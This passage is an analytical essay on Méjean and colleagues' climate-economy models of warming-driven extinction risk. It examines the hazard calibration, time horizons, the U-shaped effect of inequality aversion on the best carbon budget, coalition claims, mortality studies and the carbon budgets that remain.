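Climate-economy models typically cover a few hundred years. With a pure time preference of 1 or 2 per cent, stopping there makes little difference, because later welfare gets very little weight. Méjean and colleagues use no pure time preference, so they have to add up welfare until the chance that humanity is still alive is close to zero on every path. With a background hazard of 0.001 a year, that takes about 10,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is about 4 in 100,000.

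Méjean and colleagues warn that a short horizon can reverse the ranking and make business as usual look better than 3 °C. The costs of cutting emissions start now, whereas the benefit of a lower hazard builds slowly, because each year's reduction adds only a little to the chance that people are still alive later. A permanent extra hazard of 0.0001 removes 91 expected years, but a model that stops after 100 years counts only about half a year of that loss. One that stops after 1,000 years counts 26 years, and one that stops after 5,000 counts 88.

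The long horizon is right for this welfare measure, but it makes the results depend on consumption and temperature thousands of years from now. The working paper's charts of emissions and temperature end in 2150, but on the total view, most of the survival gain comes after that.

### How large is the risk?

Almost every policy conclusion in this study depends on $b$. Méjean and colleagues say in the 2019 draft that nobody can calibrate it, because humanity has never gone extinct. They treat it as a subjective probability and try to cover every value that cannot reasonably be ruled out.

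For the upper limit, they cite evidence that at 11 to 12 °C of warming, people could no longer shed body heat in most of the areas they now inhabit. Extinction is not certain at slightly lower temperatures, so $b$ must be below 0.1, the value at which the yearly hazard would reach 1 at about 11 °C. For the lower limit, they take 10⁻⁷, which is four orders of magnitude below the background hazard. At that value, even a century at 10 °C lowers the chance of survival only from 0.90479 to 0.90471.

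These limits are very loose. The upper one excludes only values that imply certain extinction within a year of extreme heat, so it barely constrains the risk at 2 °C or 3 °C. At $b$ = 0.01, the highest value in the 2017 tables, humanity would have an 88 per cent chance of dying out during a century at 3 °C. The lower limit is just a number small enough to be harmless, and the true value could be smaller.

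The choice of policy depends on where the plausible values of $b$ lie between these limits. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. If the planet spent that century at 3 °C, this would correspond to a $b$ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and at 2 °C to about 10⁻⁵. At these values, 2 °C is the best policy at every η if β is 0.1 or more, but on the average view it is best only if η is low. Ord's estimate is a judgement, however, and it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the value for extinction alone should be lower. At 10⁻⁶, the choice again depends on both η and β for anyone close to the average view.

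Direct harm to health cannot account for even these values. In *Climate change and population*, Pottier, Fleurbaey and colleagues modelled deaths from heat, diarrhoeal disease, malaria, dengue and undernutrition, with a death rate that rises linearly with temperature. They could calibrate this rate, unlike the extinction hazard. The abstract gives 160,000 deaths a year in the near term and almost 350,000 at the end of the century under business as usual. In a world of 10 billion people, the end-of-century figure is about 1 person in 29,000 each year, which is a terrible toll but far too low to threaten the species.

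Any serious extinction risk from warming would have to come through a chain of events. The 2019 draft describes one in which tipping points or epidemics cause migration and conflict, leading to general warfare and the collapse of global society. Méjean and colleagues concede that whether this would kill everyone is controversial, and that one may consider it "highly unlikely". Kemp recalls in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that a 1988 conference in Toronto described climate risks as "second only to a global nuclear war". This ranking does not give a yearly probability. If warming endangers humanity mainly by making war more likely, $b$ measures how much each degree adds to a danger already included in the background hazard.

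### Where warming is heading

Warming has already passed the 1 °C at which the model's hazard starts to rise. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming at 1.3 °C in 2024 and projects 2.7 °C in 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. Warming in 2100 would be 2.6 °C if governments met all their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1 °C if they also met their binding long-term targets.

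The UN Environment Programme projects similar warming of 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C with pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The programme also considers a temporary breach of 1.5 °C inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

These figures are not directly comparable with nearly 5 °C in 2150, because temperatures would keep rising after 2100 under current policies. Still, the present course looks much more like the study's 3 °C path than its business as usual. Méjean and colleagues based their argument that extinction risk is the main driver on the comparison between business as usual and 3 °C, which is now much less relevant in practice. The practical choice is between 3 °C and 2 °C, where the preferred policy is more sensitive to $b$, β and η.

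### Linear hazard, no adaptation, constant background

The choice between 3 °C and 2 °C also depends on how the extinction hazard rises with warming. Méjean and colleagues assume that it rises linearly from 1 to 10 °C, so the step from 2 °C to 3 °C adds as much risk as the step from 4 °C to 5 °C. If the hazard instead rose with the square of warming above 1 °C and equalled the linear hazard at 5 °C, going from 5 °C to 3 °C would remove 50% more risk than in the linear case, but going from 3 °C to 2 °C would remove 25% less. If extinction is possible only above 3 °C, the stricter target does not reduce extinction risk, and the choice depends on damages.

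*Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* compares linear and quadratic hazards for a sudden change that people can prepare for by saving more. The quadratic hazard calls for a higher carbon tax and less precautionary saving, because under it each extra unit of carbon adds more risk than the last. Precautionary saving is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to spend the savings, so the fixed saving rate that Méjean and colleagues use matters little in this respect.

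A linear hazard also makes uncertainty about temperature almost irrelevant. If warming is equally likely to be 2 °C or 4 °C, the expected hazard is the same as if it were certain to be 3 °C. If the hazard curves upwards, 4 °C adds more to the expected hazard than 2 °C takes away, and the fat tail that worried Weitzman matters. The linear hazard may therefore understate the value of cutting emissions when the climate's response is uncertain, though it may overstate the value of the last degree of warming avoided when the response is known.

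The model leaves out adaptation. The hazard depends on temperature alone, so a society many times richer than today's is just as likely to die out at 3 °C as a poor one. Méjean and colleagues say that they disregard any social or natural factor that might reduce the risk. They also call it a "harsh simplification" to treat extinction as an event that takes a decade, when the real process would be gradual and probably last several decades. In their defence, they say that they try a wide range of probabilities because the probabilities are so uncertain.

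Trying many values of $b$ addresses uncertainty about how high the hazard is, but not about how long it lasts. If people learn to live with the warmer climate after a century and the extra hazard disappears, an extra hazard of 0.0001 shortens humanity's expected survival by 9.5 years instead of 91, which favours laxer policies. Laxer policies are also favoured if richer societies are safer, because costly emission cuts then give up some of the protection that growth provides.

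If 0.001 is too high for the constant background hazard, the error works in the opposite direction. Méjean and colleagues defend the figure on the grounds that Stern used it and that there is little, if any, empirical basis for choosing another. But it implies a 10 per cent chance of extinction every century, for ever, from causes unrelated to climate policy. With $b$ at 10⁻⁶, staying at 3 °C permanently shortens humanity's expected existence by about 2 years if the background hazard is 0.001, and by almost 200 years if it is 0.0001. With the lower hazard, a much smaller $b$ would therefore justify the 2 °C path on the total view. Even a 10,000-year horizon would then be too short, because humanity would still have a 37 per cent chance of being alive at the end.

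## Why low and high inequality aversion both favour tight carbon budgets

Comparing three policies shows the effect of an ethical view only when that view changes which policy ranks first. In the 2019 draft, Méjean and colleagues instead looked for the best of 250 carbon budgets, each being the total carbon dioxide that a policy allows from 2015 to 2250. The budgets range from 400 billion tonnes (GtCO2), which is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C, to 5,800 GtCO2, which takes warming above 6 °C. As in 2017, they used the RESPONSE model with a fixed saving rate and a hazard that rises linearly with temperature.

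### The best of 250 budgets

If warming cannot cause extinction, the best carbon budget increases with inequality aversion, η, which is the usual result. When η is 1.7 or higher, this budget leads to at least 3 °C of warming.

Suppose the marginal hazard, $b$, is 10⁻⁷, so that a century at 3 °C adds only 0.002 percentage points to the risk of extinction. For someone with an η of 2.5 and a population weight, β, of 0.5, even this small risk lowers the best budget from 4,600 to 2,800 GtCO2. The 2017 comparison doesn't show this change because 3 °C is the best of its three policies for this person with or without the risk.

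At the same $b$ and an η of 3, the best budget is 5,000 GtCO2 on the average view and less than 1,600 on the total view. The smaller budget brings warming close to 2 °C. On the average view, a budget that small is best only when η is close to 1. When β is above 0, it can be best when η is either close to 1 or above 3, while the values in between allow more emissions, so the strictness of the best policy is U-shaped in η. This pattern persists up to a $b$ of 10⁻⁴, although tight budgets become best for more combinations of η and β as $b$ rises.

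When $b$ is between 0.001 and 0.01, the 400 GtCO2 budget is best for every η and β. It is the smallest budget in the set, so an even smaller one might be better. When $b$ is 0.1, the best budget is looser because later generations will probably never exist. Méjean and colleagues call this a "doom effect". In their 2017 paper, they had already found that business as usual beats the 3 °C policy once $b$ exceeds 0.5.

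The advice changes so sharply because emission cuts take decades to make much difference to temperature, and when $b$ is 0.1, humanity would probably die out before most of their benefit arrived. A simple calculation gives humanity only a 7 per cent chance of surviving 50 years at 1.5 °C of warming at that value, compared with 74 per cent when $b$ is 0.01.

### What a future life is worth

The following example, which is not from the papers, shows where the U comes from. Someone today consumes 10,000 a year, a person in the future will consume 100,000, and the consumption threshold, c̄, is 1,000. (The threshold of $2.70 a day from the 2017 talk comes to about the same amount over a year.) The value of one year of the future person's life, measured in years of today's consumption, is

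$$V=\frac{u(100{,}000)}{10{,}000\times 10{,}000^{-\eta}}=\frac{10^{1-\eta}-0.1^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

where the denominator is the value of a year's consumption at today's margin, as in the value of reducing extinction risk, ξ. The table splits $V$ into the part that comes from lifting the future person from the threshold to today's level, and the part that comes from making that person richer than people today.

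| η | From 1,000 to 10,000 | From 10,000 to 100,000 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 50.0 |

As inequality aversion (η) rises, the value of being richer than people today falls, which is the familiar reason for making rich descendants pay. But the value of living at today's level rather than at the threshold rises, and above η = 1 it rises faster than the first value falls. People with low and high inequality aversion therefore want humanity to survive for different reasons. Future prosperity accounts for nine tenths of the value of a future life at η = 0 but 1 per cent at η = 3, where survival would be worth almost as much if the economy never grew again.

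The example also helps explain how a $b$ of 10⁻⁷ can matter. With a background hazard of 0.001, staying at 3 °C forever shortens humanity's expected existence by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. On the total view, if the people who would have lived in those weeks would have consumed 100,000 a year, the loss is worth about 11 months of today's consumption at η = 1 and ten years of it at η = 3. A generation could spend a lot on emission cuts before the cost reached ten years' consumption.

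### How the threshold drives the result

The large values at high η depend on the threshold c̄. At η = 3, the value of the future life is almost exactly proportional to $1/\bar c^{\,2}$, so raising c̄ from 1,000 to 5,000 cuts that value from 50 years of today's consumption to 2. The ten weeks are then worth about five months' consumption instead of ten years'. If c̄ is 10,000, the same as today's consumption, the value falls steadily as η rises instead of following a U shape.

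Méjean and colleagues vary η, β and $b$ in the draft, but report no results for different values of the threshold c̄. This is a serious gap, because the choice of c̄ hardly matters at low η but can change the value of survival 25-fold at high η. It is also hard to agree on c̄, since critical-level utilitarians, for instance, would set it higher than other utilitarians.

The upturn also depends on giving population some weight. Suppose that there are two generations of equal size, one at today's consumption and one at 100,000. Let $A$ be the value of the step from the threshold to today's level and $B$ the value of the step from there to 100,000, as in the table above. The gain from the second generation's existence is then

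$$(2^{\beta}-1)\,A+2^{\beta-1}B.$$

| η | β = 0 (average view) | β = 0.1 | β = 1 (total view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.89 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 2.42 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.82 | 50.0 |

At β = 0, the term with $A$ disappears, and so does the threshold. The second generation then has value only because it raises the average, and a higher η reduces the value of that increase. At β = 0.1, the weight on $A$ is only 0.07, but $A$ grows so fast with η that its term eventually dominates. The lowest point moves from η = 1 to somewhere between 1.5 and 2. This resembles the 2017 results for β = 0.1, in which raising η favours laxer policies up to about 2 and stricter ones above that.

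### Explanations from 2017 to 2023

Méjean and colleagues have explained the U in several ways. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, they plotted the survival gain and the consumption cost of choosing 2 °C over 3 °C, for a β of 0.1 and a $b$ of 10⁻⁶. Both fall steeply as η rises, but the curves cross twice, so the survival gain is larger than the consumption cost at low and high η and smaller in between.

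In the abstract of the 2020 article, Méjean and colleagues say only that a higher η reduces both the gain and the cost. They do not say which falls faster, so their statement is equally compatible with a curve that never turns upward.

The 2019 draft offers the more intuitive explanation that a high η makes the prospect of a "short-lived and relatively poor population" particularly unattractive. If that population's poverty were the main problem, raising η should strongly favour tighter budgets on the average view, which ranks futures only by how well off people are on average. But the draft's best budgets on that view get looser as η rises. In the extinction model, extinction does not make the people who live before it any poorer. A planner with a high η instead places great value on the additional lives above the threshold.

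*Unexpected ethical consensus for averting catastrophic climate change*, a seminar by Méjean (2021), has an abstract that describes a sharp decline in population and consumption per person instead of extinction, but keeps the 2019 explanation. The 2023 article also concerns a sharp decline, but Méjean and colleagues offer a new explanation in its abstract. They write that a higher η gives less weight to the ordinary climate damage that a policy avoids and more weight to the catastrophic outcome.

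This is the best of the explanations, and it suits a partial collapse particularly well. Suppose a collapse leaves a survivor with 2,000 a year instead of 100,000. Measured in years of today's consumption, the survivor's loss is 9.8 at η = 0, 3.9 at η = 1, 4.9 at η = 2 and 12.5 at η = 3. The loss is again U-shaped in η, but the shape does not depend on c̄, because the calculation compares two levels of consumption rather than existence with non-existence. The loss can therefore rise at high η on the average view too, although a small number of survivors would have little effect on the average.

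However, the upturn requires a collapse that makes people poorer than those who pay to prevent it. If survivors still consume 20,000, twice as much as people today, the loss falls from 8 at η = 0 to 1.6 at η = 1 and 0.1 at η = 3, because an inequality-averse planner gives less weight to the losses of people who are still better off than the present generation.

The change from extinction to partial collapse may also resolve an inconsistency. According to the abstracts of both the 2019 draft and the 2023 article, β plays almost no role at extreme levels of inequality aversion. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's best budgets at η = 3, which are 5,000 GtCO2 on the average view and under 1,600 on the total view. It makes more sense if the collapse leaves poor survivors, because there is then a reason to prevent it even on the average view. The draft's figures all come from its extinction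 model, so they are not evidence of the best budgets under a partial collapse.

### Deaths short of a catastrophe

The 2017 paper ends by suggesting a model in which population falls gradually as the climate gets worse. The mortality study by Pottier and colleagues models this decline for direct harm to health. They start from the United Nations' projections of births and deaths, raise the death rate in the affected age groups as the planet warms, and match the extra deaths in 2050 to World Health Organization estimates. People who die young have no more children, so the population losses build up over generations.

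In their 2020 working paper, Pottier and colleagues estimate that business as usual would leave 20 million fewer people alive in 2100, or 0.2 per cent of the population. In the published 2021 article, they replace their own emission scenarios with standard ones. Under the warmest of these, RCP 6.0, they estimate 135,000 climate-related deaths a year in the near term and 280,000 at the end of the century, somewhat fewer than in the working paper. They conclude that the numbers are too low to affect the overall path of population.

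Ordinary climate deaths are still not negligible on the total view. If population stayed 0.2 per cent lower for as long as humanity lasted, the loss over an expected 1,000 years would equal two years of human existence. Staying at 3 °C for ever with a $b$ of 10⁻⁶ would cause a loss of about the same size, and in the 2017 study that value of $b$ is enough to make 2 °C the best policy at every η. This is a high estimate of the mortality effect, because the population shortfall might not last and stricter policies would prevent only part of it. In the working paper, deaths at the end of the century are still about half as high under the 2 °C policy as under business as usual. But at the lowest values of $b$, ordinary deaths could affect population as much as the extinction risk does, and the carbon-budget study holds population fixed unless humanity dies out.

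Pottier and colleagues left conflict, extreme weather and new viruses out of the mortality study for lack of suitable data, so it cannot show how likely a collapse is.

### Can opposed views form a coalition?

In the 2017 paper, Méjean and colleagues suggest that this U-shaped relationship could allow people on opposite sides of the debate about inequality aversion to form a coalition for ambitious climate policy. Fleurbaey and colleagues repeat the idea in their 2019 summary, and the draft of the same year adds that it may have "far-reaching consequences for international climate negotiations".

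The coalition for a tight carbon budget excludes people with intermediate inequality aversion (η). In the 2017 results for a $b$ of 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1, 2 °C is the best policy when η is at most 1 or at least 4.5, and 3 °C is best in between. This means 2 °C is best at Stern's η of 1, but 3 °C is best at the 2.25 that Nordhaus combined with Stern's time preference. Agreement between people with an η of 1 and people with an η of 4.5 is of limited use if most of those who need persuading have an η of 2.

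People with a low η and people with a high η also agree on tight budgets only under certain conditions. Without a climate-driven risk, those with a high η want the laxest policies, while at a $b$ of 0.001 everyone agrees on the tightest budget. Between these values, the two groups must give some weight to population size and accept a threshold well below today's consumption, at least if the catastrophe is extinction. They must also roughly agree on $b$, which nobody can measure. If new evidence showed that warming could not cause a catastrophe, those with a low η would still want to limit warming to 2 °C because of ordinary damage, but those with a high η would switch to business as usual.

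A high η in the formula expresses aversion to risk as well as to inequality. A coin toss between consuming 100,000 and 2,000 is as good as a certain 14,000 at η = 1, and as good as a certain 2,800 at η = 3. The formula gives the same figures when one person consumes 100,000 and another consumes 2,000, so it cannot represent someone who strongly dislikes inequality but is relaxed about risk. Such a person might not share the high-η planner's wish to insure against a partial collapse.

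In the extinction model, a high η also places a high value on additional lives, which many egalitarians would not accept. Preventing extinction adds generations who are richer than everyone before them, which increases inequality between generations. Someone who cares about inequality for its own sake could count that against survival. The conclusion that "inequality-averse" people should support tight budgets therefore depends on the effects η has in the formula besides penalising inequality.

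The claim about international negotiations has even less support, because countries argue largely about how to divide the costs among themselves, and the model does not include individual countries. The abstract of the 2023 article makes only the more defensible claim that ethical views converge on immediate climate action.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that people can agree on climate policy for different reasons. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, they surveyed philosophers about discounting and compared their answers with those of economists. As a group, the philosophers strongly supported a 2 per cent social discount rate, which most of the economists also backed. When Nesje and colleagues put the experts' views into an updated version of DICE, they found support in both disciplines for emission paths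 in line with the United Nations' climate targets. The philosophers and economists still disagreed about how climate policy should account for the ethics of intergenerational welfare.

People can easily agree on a discount rate despite such differences. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, someone with no pure time preference and an η of 1 arrives at a rate of 2 per cent, and so does someone with a pure time preference of 1 per cent and an η of 0.5. But this agreement comes from the discount rate, not from a fear of catastrophe that grows at high η, so the survey makes a broad coalition more believable without confirming the one that Méjean and colleagues propose.

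### How much of the budget is left

The world has already used up the tightest budget in the draft. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, were 42.8 GtCO2 in 2025 and had grown by an average of 0.3 per cent a year over the previous decade, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. That growth rate implies emissions of about 460 GtCO2 from 2015 to 2025. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects another 43.3 GtCO2 for 2026, bringing the total to about 500. Because the draft's budget runs to 2250, the world could still meet it in principle, but from now on it would have to remove about 100 GtCO2 more from the atmosphere than it emits.

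CSIRO estimates the remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 150 GtCO2, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Adding emissions since 2015 brings the total to well over 600 GtCO2, so the draft's 400 GtCO2 budget for 1.5 °C was stricter than current estimates imply. For 2 °C, the remaining budget is 1,035 GtCO2, or 24 years of emissions, which is close to what is left of the 1,600 GtCO2 that the draft associates with warming near 2 °C.
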